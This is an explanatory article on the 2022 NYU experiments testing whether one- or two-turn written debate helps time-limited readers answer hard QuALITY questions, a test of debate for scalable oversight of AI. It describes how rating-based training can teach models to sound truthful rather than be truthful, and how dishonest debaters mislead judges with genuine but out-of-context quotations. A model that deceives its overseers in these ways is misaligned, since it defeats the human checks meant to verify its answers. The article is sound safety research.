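# The 2022 negative results on single-turn and two-turn debate in hard reading comprehension

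## What the experiments were meant to test

In 2022 a research group based at New York University published two experiments on whether written arguments help people answer hard questions about a story they have no time to read. Each question had two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and hired writers who knew the story argued for each. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, April 2022) reported that people who read one argument for each answer, alongside short quotations from the story, did no better than people who saw only the quotations. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022) reported that accuracy still did not improve when each argument was followed by a rebuttal and people had more time and could decline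 to answer.

The two experiments were an early test of debate as an AI safety method, meant to get trustworthy answers from systems that know more than their users. People played every role, and most of the texts were science fiction stories.

### Answers that the user cannot check

Language models often give answers that sound reasonable but are false. The problem is worse when the user has no easy way to check an answer and it comes with a convincing explanation. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Samuel Bowman, a co-author of both studies, gave the example of a new disease. He wrote that a model might combine enough scientific literature to propose better drug candidates than any person could, but that if it does so unreliably, and nobody knows why it gives its answers, the proposals are close to useless. He therefore cared more about reliability than coverage,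 and could accept a method that leaves many questions open if the answers it does settle on are correct.

The same difficulty affects training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a procedure commonly used to tune language models, developers ask people to rate a model's outputs and then reward the kind of output that people rate highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this procedure trains the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. This can happen even if the model does not intend to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) notes that a system trained on human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people rate best.

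Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that still works once the models reach broadly human-level performance.

### The debate proposal

One candidate method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, described as a game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each debater's only goal is to persuade the judge. Developers would train the debaters by self-play,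 in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs did. After training, developers could use the opening answer to each new question without staging a debate.

Debate might seem to train debaters to lie well, so the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who opens with a falsehood is easy to refute, and over many games both sides should come to tell the truth as persuasively as they can. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical matter, to be settled separately for each kind of question and judge.

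"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. A judge who stopped reading after the third statement would have picked Alaska for a bad reason. The proposed debate therefore ends when one debater no longer expects a further statement to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers instead fixed the number of statements in advance, first at one per side and then at two.

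By design, the exchange about passports also leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, prices and the season. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each will steer towards the point where the other is weakest, so the outcome on that path is evidence about the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching one game of Go between two professionals. The amateur cannot assess the moves, but can see who won and infer who is probably the better player. They supported this intuition with results from complexity theory about how far a limited judge could get in principle.

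Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. Judges who follow arguments carefully, and give up a bias when someone exposes it, could reach answers they would never have found alone. But judges who welcome whatever confirms their existing beliefs would reward the debater who exploits that weakness, and would end up worse off. Irving and Askell suspected that some threshold of ability separates these two cases, and they did not know which side of it real people fall on.

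The 2018 proposal could not settle this. In its one experiment with measured results, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of the images, even though the liar could pick whichever false digit was easiest to defend. This shows that debate can favour honesty under some conditions, but it is weak evidence about whether it would do so when the judges are people reading prose.

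### Reading time in place of expertise

In a debate experiment with human judges, the experimenters must know the right answer so that they can score the result, the judge must not know it, and the debaters must know more than the judge. In 2018 there were few tasks on which an AI system outclassed a person and could also argue about it. Irving and colleagues suggested replacing a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more", by giving the debaters a source of information that the judge cannot see. They also suggested requiring one debater to be honest and the other to lie, whereas in the original game both may choose their answers freely. With fixed sides, an honest debater who can beat any liar shows that honesty is the winning strategy. The 2022 studies kept the fixed sides and adapted the idea of giving debaters information that the judge lacks.

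A related design is called sandwiching. Bowman and colleagues set it out in detail, following a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It needs a task at which a model's ability already falls between that of a typical person and that of an expert. Non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of the model, which they cannot trust, without any help from experts or anything experts have already written. Experts check how well the non-experts did only at the end. In the example that Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on a great deal of medical research, but also on a great deal of debunked research and uninformed online chatter. Clinicians then review the outcome. The non-experts are in roughly the position everybody would be in with a system more capable than the best human experts, except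 that in the experiment experts can still catch the mistakes.

Real experts are costly and hard to recruit in large numbers, so the New York group used reading time as a substitute for expertise. Someone who has carefully read a story of about 5,000 words counts as an expert on questions about it, and anyone else counts as a layperson. According to Bowman and colleagues, such a story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so an experimenter can make a competent adult a non-expert by not allowing enough time to read it. The group had already built a suitable set of long texts and multiple-choice questions, called QuALITY, and its answer key could replace the experts who would otherwise check the results. Readers without a time limit get about 89 percent of its harder questions right, so hurried readers have considerable room to improve.

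The task does fairly well against Irving and Askell's requirements for a good test task. The true answers are known, the false ones can be made plausible, and the debaters know more than the judge. The judge can also check claims against quotations, which are copied from the story and so cannot themselves be lies. The task less clearly meets the requirement that the full proof of an answer be too long to fit into the debate. Without that limit, the honest debater could just write the proof out. A whole story is far too long to quote, but some questions can be settled by a sentence or two. Michael and colleagues, from the same group, left out such questions when they returned to the problem in 2023.

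The substitution also changes what the judge lacks. A hurried reader lacks facts about the plot but can reason about them as well as the writers can. Someone supervising a system with superhuman skill in chemistry would lack the necessary concepts too. In the single-turn paper, Parrish and colleagues distinguish dense technical texts, which require expert knowledge, from long texts in which anyone could find the answer given enough time, and they openly chose the second, easier case. One might expect debate to work better there, which is partly why its failure was worth reporting.

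Judges in both studies could see the stories but lacked the time to read them from beginning to end. In the single-turn study, the entire story was on the screen for 90 seconds, and judges could click a quotation to go to its place in the story. In the two-turn study, judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, again with the story available. The one exception was a pilot for the two-turn study, in which judges gave their first two verdicts without the story. Short descriptions of the studies can give the impression that judges never saw the stories. For instance, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) refers to short debates "without full information access", which a reader could take to mean that the text was hidden.

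Later experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and by Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hid the text from the judge altogether. The difference matters because a judge who can search the story may find the answer without relying on the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, list it among the reasons Michael and colleagues gave for reaching a different result from the 2022 studies.

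### Why people wrote the arguments

In 2019, Irving and Askell proposed testing debate as a method for supervising AI through social science experiments with human debaters, because the AI systems of the time were far from able to debate in ordinary language. Findings about which debates people judge well could then apply to machine debaters once these existed.

By 2022 language models wrote fluently but still struggled with long stories. Bowman recalled that they "weren't quite reliable enough to be interesting" as debaters on this task. If Parrish and colleagues had used models and found no benefit, they couldn't have told whether debate had failed or the models had misread the plot. Skilled human writers remove much of that doubt. They stand in for a future system that understands the text thoroughly and can argue either side of it. The group also hoped the written arguments would grow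 into a dataset for teaching models to explain competing answers and cite evidence for them.

Many people are inclined to tell the truth, and if they argue half-heartedly for a wrong answer, debate looks better than it is. The researchers therefore assigned each writer an answer to defend and paid a bonus whenever a judge chose it, with a larger bonus for wrong answers because they are harder to defend. A fair test also requires the honest writer to be good at exposing lies. Otherwise, debate will look worse than it is.

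Earlier trials with people had been informal, with mixed results. Irving and Askell tried a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. They also staged a debate on a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, not knowing what the judge was thinking, never corrected the mistake. In their next attempt, they let a judge ask questions during the debate. The judges in the 2022 studies read finished texts and could not reply to the writers.

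### What the judges saw

In these studies, a turn is one statement from each side. A single-turn debate has one argument for each answer, and the two writers work independently. A two-turn debate adds a counter-argument to each. The writers could include snippets with every argument, which are short verbatim quotations from the passage (the full text that a question is about).

To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of everything else on the screen, the researchers showed judges different amounts of material.

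| Condition | Label in the papers | What the judge sees | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage-only | P | The passage, under a time limit | Single-turn study |
| Snippet | PS | The passage and the snippets for both answers | Both studies |
| Argument | PSA | The passage, the snippets and the arguments | Both studies |

Comparing the first condition with the second shows how much it helps to have someone point to the relevant lines. Comparing the second with the third shows what the arguments add once the reader has those lines. The arguments brought no gain in either study. Pointing to the lines did help in the single-turn study, so Parrish and colleagues dropped the passage-only condition from the follow-up.

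The choice of baseline matters a good deal for how one reads the two papers' titles. In the single-turn study, judges who had the passage, snippets and arguments were more accurate than judges who had only the passage, so debate would have counted as a modest success against that weaker baseline. The debaters picked the snippets in order to win, so the contest between them had already shaped what judges saw in the snippet condition. The negative finding is that judges who already had each side's chosen quotations, and some time with the story, gained nothing measurable from also reading each side's arguments, which is a narrower claim than "debate does not help."

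## How the hard questions and wrong answers were chosen

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wrote the questions in *QuALITY* so that people could answer them after reading a long text but not after skimming it. They wanted to test language models, most of which could then process only a few hundred words at a time. The 2022 studies reused these questions to test debate, and how the questions were made affects how much a debate over them can achieve.

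The dataset draws on 381 texts of up to about 6,000 words each. Three quarters are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The rest are articles from the magazine *Slate* and other nonfiction. Pang and colleagues required question writers to read the whole text first, whereas earlier datasets of this kind had often relied on summaries or excerpts.

### Writing and checking the questions

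The group hired 22 freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each passage, and each wrote ten questions with four answer options. The instructions suggested asking about characters' feelings and motives, the causes of events, the lesson of the text, or what would have happened if a character had chosen differently. Few such questions can be answered by copying a line from the passage. Writers earned a bonus for each question that hurried readers got wrong and careful readers got right, and on average they earned it for about four questions in ten.

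Five people recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk then answered each question under a time limit. They could first study the question and its options for as long as they liked. When they pressed a button, the passage appeared for 40 seconds, and they could skim it or search for keywords. After it disappeared, they had five seconds to answer. They got 48.2 percent of the questions right, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 39.5 percent in the first round to 58.4 percent in the last, probably because they got better at searching, so questions written late in the project had to be hard for more practised skimmers.

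In a separate check without a time limit, three or five annotators read the passage carefully and answered all 20 questions about it, which took most of an hour. They also recorded whether each question had a single best answer, how much of the passage a reader would need to answer it, and which wrong option was the best distractor.

Pang and colleagues kept a question if more than half of the untimed annotators agreed on its answer and more than half called it answerable and unambiguous. That left 6,737 of 7,620 questions. They labelled a question hard if most of the timed annotators got it wrong, which gave 3,360 hard questions, just under half of those kept.

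"Hard" means hard to answer by skimming. The label is a poor guide to how much reasoning, or even how much text, a question requires. Annotators thought a reader needed a third of the passage or more for only 26.1 percent of the hard questions, compared with 21.7 percent of the easy ones. For nearly a fifth of the hard questions, they thought a sentence or two would be enough. The annotators agreed poorly with one another on these ratings, so the figures are rough. Still, they suggest that many hard questions depend on a stretch of text that a hurried reader fails to find. Debate ought to help with those questions because either writer can point to the right place, though a bare quotation can do that too.

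### Human and model scores

To estimate how well people do with enough time, the group gave 367 of the questions to new annotators, three per question, and took the majority answer. The majority answer was correct on 93.5 percent of these questions and 89.1 percent of the hard ones among them. A single careful reader would probably do a little worse than a panel of three.

The best model that Pang and colleagues tested in 2021 reached 55.4 percent. It picked out sentences that seemed relevant, then answered from those. The same model got 43.3 percent when it saw only the questions and options, so the wording of the options offers clues to the answer. By September 2024, when the group's public leaderboard, NYU MLL's *QuALITY*, was last updated, the top system had scored 83.1 percent overall and 77.3 percent on the hard questions. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge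 Memory*, report 72.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, when it was given the full text. Neither result comes from one of the strongest models of 2026.

### From four options to two

Each QuALITY question has three wrong options, and each debate used only one. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues kept a wrong option if at least three of the five timed readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the untimed readers had named it the best distractor. In about half of the cases, the same option met both tests. They discarded questions where no option met either test, and later removed some that were ambiguous according to QuALITY's records. The two-turn study reused the remaining questions and the arguments written for them.

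This rule makes "hard" in the titles of the two debate papers a little looser than QuALITY's own definition. If three of the five timed readers chose the same wrong option, the question qualifies under both, because most of the timed readers missed it. But a question could also qualify under this rule through the opinion of the untimed readers alone, even if most of the timed readers had answered it correctly.

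Cutting the options to two means a judge who guesses is right half the time. The researchers kept a plausible wrong answer for the dishonest writer to defend, which is reasonable in a test of debate because a capable liar would pick one. If they had drawn the wrong answer at random, many judges would have dismissed it immediately, and the experiment would have had little room to show any effect of the arguments.

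The two ways a distractor could qualify probably select different kinds of wrong answer. A distractor that fools skimmers is likely to match words they can find quickly, which gives a writer arguing for it lines to quote. One that careful readers single out is more likely to be close in meaning to the right answer. Judges in the single-turn study were slightly less accurate when only the careful readers had picked the distractor, whether or not the judges saw arguments.

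Choosing strong distractors also makes close calls more common in the sample. QuALITY asked its annotators whether one option was "the most correct", which leaves room for another option to be partly correct. A partly correct answer is harder to refute than an entirely false one, because an honest opponent has to show that it is worse than the alternative, and the judge has to weigh the two.

### False answers and debatable ones

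After the two-turn study, four of its authors read four randomly chosen passages and everything the writers had produced about them. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the writers had faced at least two classes of question.

Factual questions have one clearly correct option and one false one. Writers defending the correct option mostly quoted the relevant facts. Their opponents improvised more, taking facts out of context or making things up, and were at a strong disadvantage. The two arguments were more evenly matched on interpretive questions, such as those about the mood of a story. Several raters thought these questions might be open to debate, with one answer better or more complete than the other but neither false. The researchers suspected that interpretive questions were a large part of what made reading comprehension a difficult setting for debate.

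They gave no count of the two classes and did not compare judges' accuracy between them, so this remains a suspicion. For a rough idea of the numbers, Pang and colleagues sorted 500 QuALITY questions by the reasoning each seemed to need. Of the 251 hard questions, 76 (about 30 percent) called for interpretation or a grasp of symbolism, compared with 25 percent of the easy ones. One example is the question of how a character named Meredith feels about the rest of the crew.

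The line between the classes can also shift during a debate. The two-turn paper prints one exchange in full, about a question Parrish and colleagues picked at random. The story is Smith's *The Snare* (1956). Explorers on the Moon find a huge alien ship, and when four of them climb inside, it shuts the door and sets off for its makers' planet. The machine that runs the ship tells them its masters left it there thousands of years ago out of curiosity about the human race, and now want to question and examine them. One of the four, Kane, starts to strangle the narrator and threatens to kill everyone on board. The machine cannot restrain him and does not want to arrive with corpses, so it agrees to turn back.

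The question asks for the alien ship's main concern in *The Snare*. In the correct option, it is to deliver the passengers unharmed "to its master". In the distractor, it is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters who are hunting them, but the story has no bounty hunters. The authors don't assign the question to either class, though a reader of the story would call it factual.

The writer defending the bounty-hunter answer pointed out that the machine speaks of its "masters" in the plural, whereas the correct option has only one master. The writer then quoted Kane asking what the machine's concern about damaged passengers might "indicate", and presented the line as a hint that the masters are bounty hunters. In the story, Kane is working out that the machine has a conscience and can therefore be blackmailed. The counter-argument on the same side cited the words "The end of the line" as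 evidence of a trap, but Kane grunts them on reaching the end of a corridor. All of these quotations are genuine, and a judge who sees only the snippets cannot tell that they are used misleadingly.

The honest writer's best point was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no snippet can show that something is missing. A judge with access to the text could search for the word and find nothing. The dishonest writer, however, had prepared for that by claiming that the bounty hunters were likely "from context clues", which turned a question of fact into one of interpretation. The honest writer then went too far by claiming that the story never refers to the passengers as captives, although Kane complains that they will be prisoners. A judge who came across Kane's complaint might well have trusted the dishonest writer.

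### Reasons that are hard to put into words

*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) announced the single-turn result on the AI Alignment Forum, an online forum for safety researchers. Beth Barnes, who had run her own debates on questions about a short story, was among those who replied. She had come to expect that debate would not work reliably on such questions, mainly because some were about subtext.

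Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a passage implies that a character is jealous. A reader may be confident that it does, and be right, without being able to say which words gave that impression. Barnes described such a belief as a mixture of prior expectations about what a text is likely to mean and many small adjustments for style and word choice, which people cannot fully observe in themselves. Debate requires the honest debater to give reasons that the judge can inspect. If the honest debater does not know the reasons for the belief, the ones it gives may be no better than those a dishonest debater invents.

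Barnes also pointed out that the evidence for an answer may be scattered over many weak quotations. The honest debater then has to estimate the strength of each one and argue both that there are, say, ten quotations in favour and that each adds something new. If each quotation multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.5, ten independent quotations would take an undecided judge to odds of about 58 to 1, but ten that reflect a single underlying fact would take the judge only to 1.5 to 1. A skilled opponent would therefore attack the quotations' independence rather than the individual quotations.

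Writers in the single-turn study could attach at most three snippets to an argument. In this example, three independent quotations bring the odds to only about 3.4 to 1, and the other side may well find three weak quotations of its own. The judge can't tell whether a writer chose those three from ten or found only three. For such questions, the format can remove most of the honest side's advantage, however good the writer is.

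Barnes guessed that the New York group got its result because its debates were too short. She did not think subtext explained it. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, said in the same discussion that QuALITY seemed to produce clearer failures than the material Barnes had used, though he had looked only at the samples in the paper. Both comments are reasons not to blame the questions alone.

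### Whether these are simply bad questions

Another commenter, TLW, raised the more basic objection that a multiple-choice question may just be a poor one if people can write high-quality arguments for several of its answers. On this view, the judges failed because the questions had no definite answer.

Bowman replied that in most cases one of the two arguments was quite misleading, and so not of high quality in the usual sense. But readers under a time limit could not reliably tell which one. He added that people with no arguments and no time limit get about 90 percent of the questions right.

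Careful readers who had never seen a passage before mostly chose the same option out of four, which is good evidence against the claim that the questions have no right answer. Some doubt remains about individual questions. The new panel's majority differed from the official answer on roughly one hard question in nine, and QuALITY accepted an answer even when only two of three annotators supported it. The dishonest writer may have had a fair case on some of these questions.

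The 90 percent figure doesn't show that a writer can demonstrate the right answer to someone who hasn't read the story. Careful readers might all conclude from many small cues that Meredith resents the crew, yet be unable to convey those cues in a short argument with three quotations. Michael and colleagues and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* later applied stricter filters, using only questions that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. This removes most questions with disputed answers, but it can keep questions whose answer readers agree on but can't easily justify.

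## One argument for each answer

For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues advertised the writing job on the freelancing platform Upwork and received 112 applications. Twenty-four applicants completed a paid trial, in which they studied a passage with ten model arguments and then wrote ten arguments about a new passage. Two of the researchers scored each trial on how convincing the arguments were, how useful the snippets were, and how closely someone had to read an argument for it to settle the question. The 14 applicants with the best scores got the job.

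Each writer worked on up to 26 passages. They read each passage in full, then argued for one of the two answers to each of 11 to 15 questions, with right and wrong answers assigned about equally often. An argument could be at most 500 characters long, or roughly 85 words, and had to come with one to three snippets of at most 250 characters each. These limits were meant to let a judge read everything in the time allowed. The researchers did not tell the writers which answer was correct until the judges had given their verdicts, though someone who has just read a passage will usually know.

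The writers earned $18 per passage plus bonuses. During the writing phase, five judges from a separate pool read the arguments for each question. For each judge who chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer received $0.10 if the answer was right, or $0.50 if it was wrong and so harder to defend. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per passage, which brought the writers' pay to about $21 an hour. By a rough calculation, that average implies that these judges picked the wrong answer a little over a quarter of the time, and that defending a wrong answer earned nearly twice the bonus of defending a right one.

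There is little sign that the writers saved their effort for the wrong answers, even though these rates paid them five times as much there for winning over one more judge. For the follow-up study, Parrish and colleagues took all the arguments on four randomly chosen passages and scored each out of 10, according to whether the grader could think of a better argument for the same answer. Arguments for right answers averaged 7.5 and arguments for wrong answers 7.2.

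The released dataset contains 2,944 arguments about 112 passages. Half of the arguments are for right answers, and each argument has an average of 2.4 snippets. The writers produced more arguments than the dataset contains, because the researchers held back those about passages in QuALITY's secret test set.

### Judging against the clock

The judges came from Mechanical Turk. Of 400 people who took a short reading test, 249 scored above the 90 percent threshold, and 194 of those went on to judge. A judge could study the question and its two answers for as long as they liked before starting the 90-second timer. When it ran out, the passage, snippets and arguments disappeared, and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose. If they chose nothing, the researchers counted the answer as wrong. Judges learned immediately after each task whether they were right.

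Three people judged each question in each condition. Every judge rotated through the passage-only, snippet and argument conditions over three rounds, in a random and balanced order, and nobody judged the same question in two conditions. People differ a lot at this task, so without the rotation, a condition that happened to have better readers would have looked better than it was.

Judges earned $0.15 per task and another $0.40 for a correct answer. This split was meant to discourage guessing, but it was not enough on its own, because someone who guessed instantly would still have made $0.35 per task on average and could have completed many more tasks in an hour than someone who read the material. The researchers therefore made about one task in ten a catch trial, which looked like any other task but was easy for anyone paying attention. In the passage-only condition, judges could answer these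 questions with a quick word search. In the other two conditions, the wrong answer came with snippets or an argument taken from a different question about the same passage, so its support was plainly irrelevant.

Judges who scored below 60 percent on the catch trials, after at least five in one condition, could do no more tasks. Only 6.2 percent were excluded this way, and the median judge got 88.9 percent of the catch trials right, so careless clicking can't explain the results. The trials are less informative about how well judges weighed the arguments, because it is much easier to notice that an argument is about something else than to notice that it is misleading.

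### Two arguments about Si Pond

Parrish and colleagues print one pair of arguments in full. The arguments are about Reynolds's *Spaceman on a Spree* (1963), which is available online. In the story, Si Pond, the world's only trained space pilot, retires at thirty after six trips. His employers, who badly want him to keep flying, give him a banquet and a gold watch. He goes to Manhattan to celebrate. In the Kudos Room, a hotel bar known for its famous customers, a woman named Natalie notices his spaceman's lapel pin and then works out who he is.

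The question is what clearly showed Si's humility. The right answer is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity at the Kudos Room, and the distractor is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet.

The writer defending the right answer argued that Si is in awe of the bar and remembers dreaming about this sort of thing in his spacecraft, that he seems taken aback when Natalie recognises him and plays down his status, and that he is as star-struck by her beauty as she is by his fame. Each point came with a snippet. The writer defending the distractor argued that people in Si's profession expected a high standard of living and valued symbols of prestige, but that Si did not care for such symbols. He would have preferred something more practical than a gold watch, and he wanted only enough money for the necessities of life. In this writer's snippets, the narrator says that Si "didn't have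 their standards", that he would rather retire on a small income than make more trips, and that he would have liked a more tangible reward than the watch.

Both arguments look sound to someone who has not read the story. All six quotations are genuine, both writers cite them by number, and each argument describes a familiar kind of humility, either not knowing that one is famous or wanting very little. The arguments don't contradict each other, so a judge cannot use one to catch a mistake in the other.

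The argument for the distractor omits how Si behaved at the banquet, which is what the answer is about, but this gap is easy to miss in 90 seconds. In the story, "quaintness" describes the watch, which winds itself by the wearer's movements. The snippet about a more tangible reward also stops just before the narrator's example, "a few shares of Variable Basic", which is stock that pays its owner an income. Si would have liked money, and he is not indifferent to prestige either. Before he goes out, he carefully attaches his space pin, reasoning that "a bit of prestige" does no harm on a night on the town.

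The argument for the right answer also has problems. Its second snippet describes Si as "disconcerted by the sudden reversal". The reversal is Natalie's change of tone after snubbing him, but the writer took Si's reaction for surprise at being recognised. At this point Natalie has seen only the pin. The snippet ends with Si's reply, "Yeah ... sure." A moment later, he points to the pin and tells her that nobody can wear one without having made at least a Moon run, which sounds more like boasting than humility.

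The honest writer left out two lines that would have been better evidence. The first snippet stops partway through a sentence in which Si turns to look at the other customers. In the next sentence, he is disappointed to find "no recognizable celebrities" among them, and it does not occur to him that he might be one. Later, when Natalie calls him a veteran of six exploration runs, the narrator says he answers "modestly" that two of them were only to the Moon.

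Clicking on the first snippet would have taken the judge to the text right beside the sentence about celebrities, and clicking on the snippet about the watch would have revealed the shares. In this example, the quotations were useful mainly as links to the surrounding text, and neither argument included guidance on where to look next.

### Accuracy in the three conditions

Judges did best in the snippet condition and worst in the passage-only condition. The order was the same whether Parrish and colleagues counted the questions that all three judges got right or those that at least two got right. They also break accuracy down by which of the two distractor tests the wrong answer had met. The last column shows differences calculated from their figures.

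| How the distractor qualified | Passage-only (%) | Snippet (%) | Argument (%) | Argument minus snippet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 | −1.6 |
| Fooled hurried readers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 | −2.8 |
| Chosen by careful readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 | −4.6 |

Judges were less accurate with arguments than with snippets alone in every row. About half of the questions belong in the top row, and Parrish and colleagues do not give the split between the other two rows. Whatever the split, judges who read the arguments must have been about two to three points less accurate overall than judges who saw only the snippets. Snippets alone improved accuracy by about five to eight points over the bare passage.

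Parrish and colleagues thought it unlikely that a distractor close in meaning to the right answer helped dishonest writers, because the questions in the bottom row were harder in all three conditions, and the difference was largest when judges saw no arguments. That is a fair point, although this row also had the largest drop in accuracy from snippets alone to snippets with arguments. The row probably covers the fewest questions or nearly so, and it would be unwise to conclude much from it.

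Judges in the passage-only condition did best on questions whose distractor had qualified only by fooling QuALITY's hurried readers. This puzzled the researchers, because these judges did much the same task as the hurried readers and should have struggled most with those distractors. The judges had more time and only two answers to consider, which made the task easier, but Parrish and colleagues admit that this doesn't explain why these questions became the easiest. Chance may be part of the reason. Only five hurried readers had answered each question, so some distractors will have attracted three of them by luck, and new readers would not fall for those as often.

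Among judges who completed at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The gain was similar in all three conditions, even though judges who saw arguments found out after every task whether an argument had misled them. This is some evidence against the explanation that the arguments didn't help because people need experience to use them well. Fifty tasks is not much practice, though, and the feedback told judges only which answer was right, not what was wrong with the losing argument.

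Scores varied far more between judges than between conditions. Judges who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others. The correlation was 0.30 between passage-only and snippet scores, 0.43 between passage-only and argument scores, and 0.15 between snippet and argument scores. Parrish and colleagues took this as a sign of real differences in skill, such as in choosing which words to search for. The correlations would probably be higher if each person had judged more questions. The released data average only about 23 questions per judge per condition, few enough that luck alone can easily move someone's score by ten points. This also makes the differences between the three correlations hard to interpret.

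The researchers also checked whether particular words made an argument successful. They compared the right-answer arguments that no judge had chosen with those that one, two or three judges had chosen, and found the same few common words in each group, such as "earth", "ship" and "planet". A more sensitive measure of which words were associated with success also showed no clear pattern. So judges do not seem to have relied on a verbal habit that distinguished honest writers from dishonest ones.

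### How large a benefit the study could have missed

We learn little from finding no improvement if the study was too small to detect one. With 100 judgments per condition, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 12 points, so a large benefit from the arguments could easily have gone unnoticed.

The single-turn study was much bigger than that. The released arguments cover 1,472 questions, which with three judgments each makes 4,416 judgments per condition. If about 72 percent of the answers are correct, the standard error of the accuracy in one condition is

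√(0.72 × 0.28 / 4,416) ≈ 0.0068,

or 0.68 percentage points. The difference between two conditions has a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.96 points, and the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 1.9 points. On the same assumptions, the study had roughly a four in five chance of detecting a true gain of 2.7 points as statistically significant. It could therefore have missed a gain of one or two points quite easily, but would probably have noticed one of four or five.

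This rough calculation ignores clustering and treats every judgment as independent. But three judges saw each pair of arguments, and an argument that misled one of them was more likely to mislead the others. If all three always agreed, each question would effectively supply one judgment instead of three, and the margin would grow to about 3.2 points. Each judge's answers also resemble one another, though the rotation through the conditions reduces that problem. Two things would make the margin smaller. The same questions appeared in every condition, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and the study probably included more questions than the researchers released.

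The study found a loss of two to three points. Adding the margin of 1.9 points still leaves no gain, and adding the wider margin of 3.2 points leaves a gain of about one point at most. The judges who had snippets scored about 16 points below the 89 percent that careful readers reach on QuALITY's hard questions, so any undetected benefit would have closed very little of that gap.

Taken at face value, the same arithmetic suggests that the arguments did some harm. Parrish and colleagues reported no significance test for this comparison and wrote only that the arguments had no clear effect. In the follow-up, they called these results "mostly null". Their caution seems right given the uncertainty about clustering. It is plausible that the arguments did a little harm, but not that they helped to a useful degree.

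More judgments would have reduced the margin of error, but the finding would still apply only to arguments by 14 particular writers, at most 500 characters long and read in at most 90 seconds. The arguments may also have helped judges on some questions and misled them on slightly more, and these effects would mostly cancel out in the average. If so, it would be worth finding out which questions were in each group.

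### What the researchers made of it

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments misled some judges because the writers had not seen each other's arguments and so could not point out the faults in them. In the Si Pond example, the honest writer would have needed only one sentence to point out that the other argument never describes Pond's behaviour at the banquet. The researchers wrote that debate may need more than one turn to be useful.

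Rebuttals could plausibly favor the honest writer, but they help whichever side uses them better. The dishonest writer could have used one to quote Si showing off his space pin, which would have damaged the case for the right answer. A single-turn study cannot test which side would gain more from rebuttals.

Some later evidence bears indirectly on the guess. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes experiments in which language models debated answers to code and logic problems before a weaker model. Opening statements alone worked as well as debates with rebuttals. But the critic in those experiments had seen the proposed solution before its opening statement, so unlike the writers in the single-turn study, it could already attack specific mistakes.

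Parrish and colleagues did not regard their result as strong evidence against debate in general. They cited courtrooms as a reason to keep exploring it, and expected explanations to help people on some tasks under some conditions. They were more troubled that some judges had come to mistrust the arguments altogether, so they asked whether it is a mistake to show people deliberately misleading material. They answered that language models already mislead people, and that this may do more harm when nothing warns the reader that an explanation could be wrong.

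In his post of 12 April 2022, Bowman described the study as an early write-up that he would normally have held back for longer. He called the result "a very slight update" towards the view that debate is hard to use in practice for alignment, and said it probably shouldn't change anyone's opinion of debate unless they cared about this exact, very restricted use of it. This seems about right, because the study measured the effect of the arguments quite precisely but left out any back-and-forth.

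When asked where single-turn debate might work, Bowman said he had no particular reason for optimism. There might be fairly simple questions for which someone could set out a complete argument in which any flaw would be obvious. Otherwise the method depends on an extremely careful judge, and nobody can be that careful in 90 seconds. He expected debates with several turns to be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence their course.

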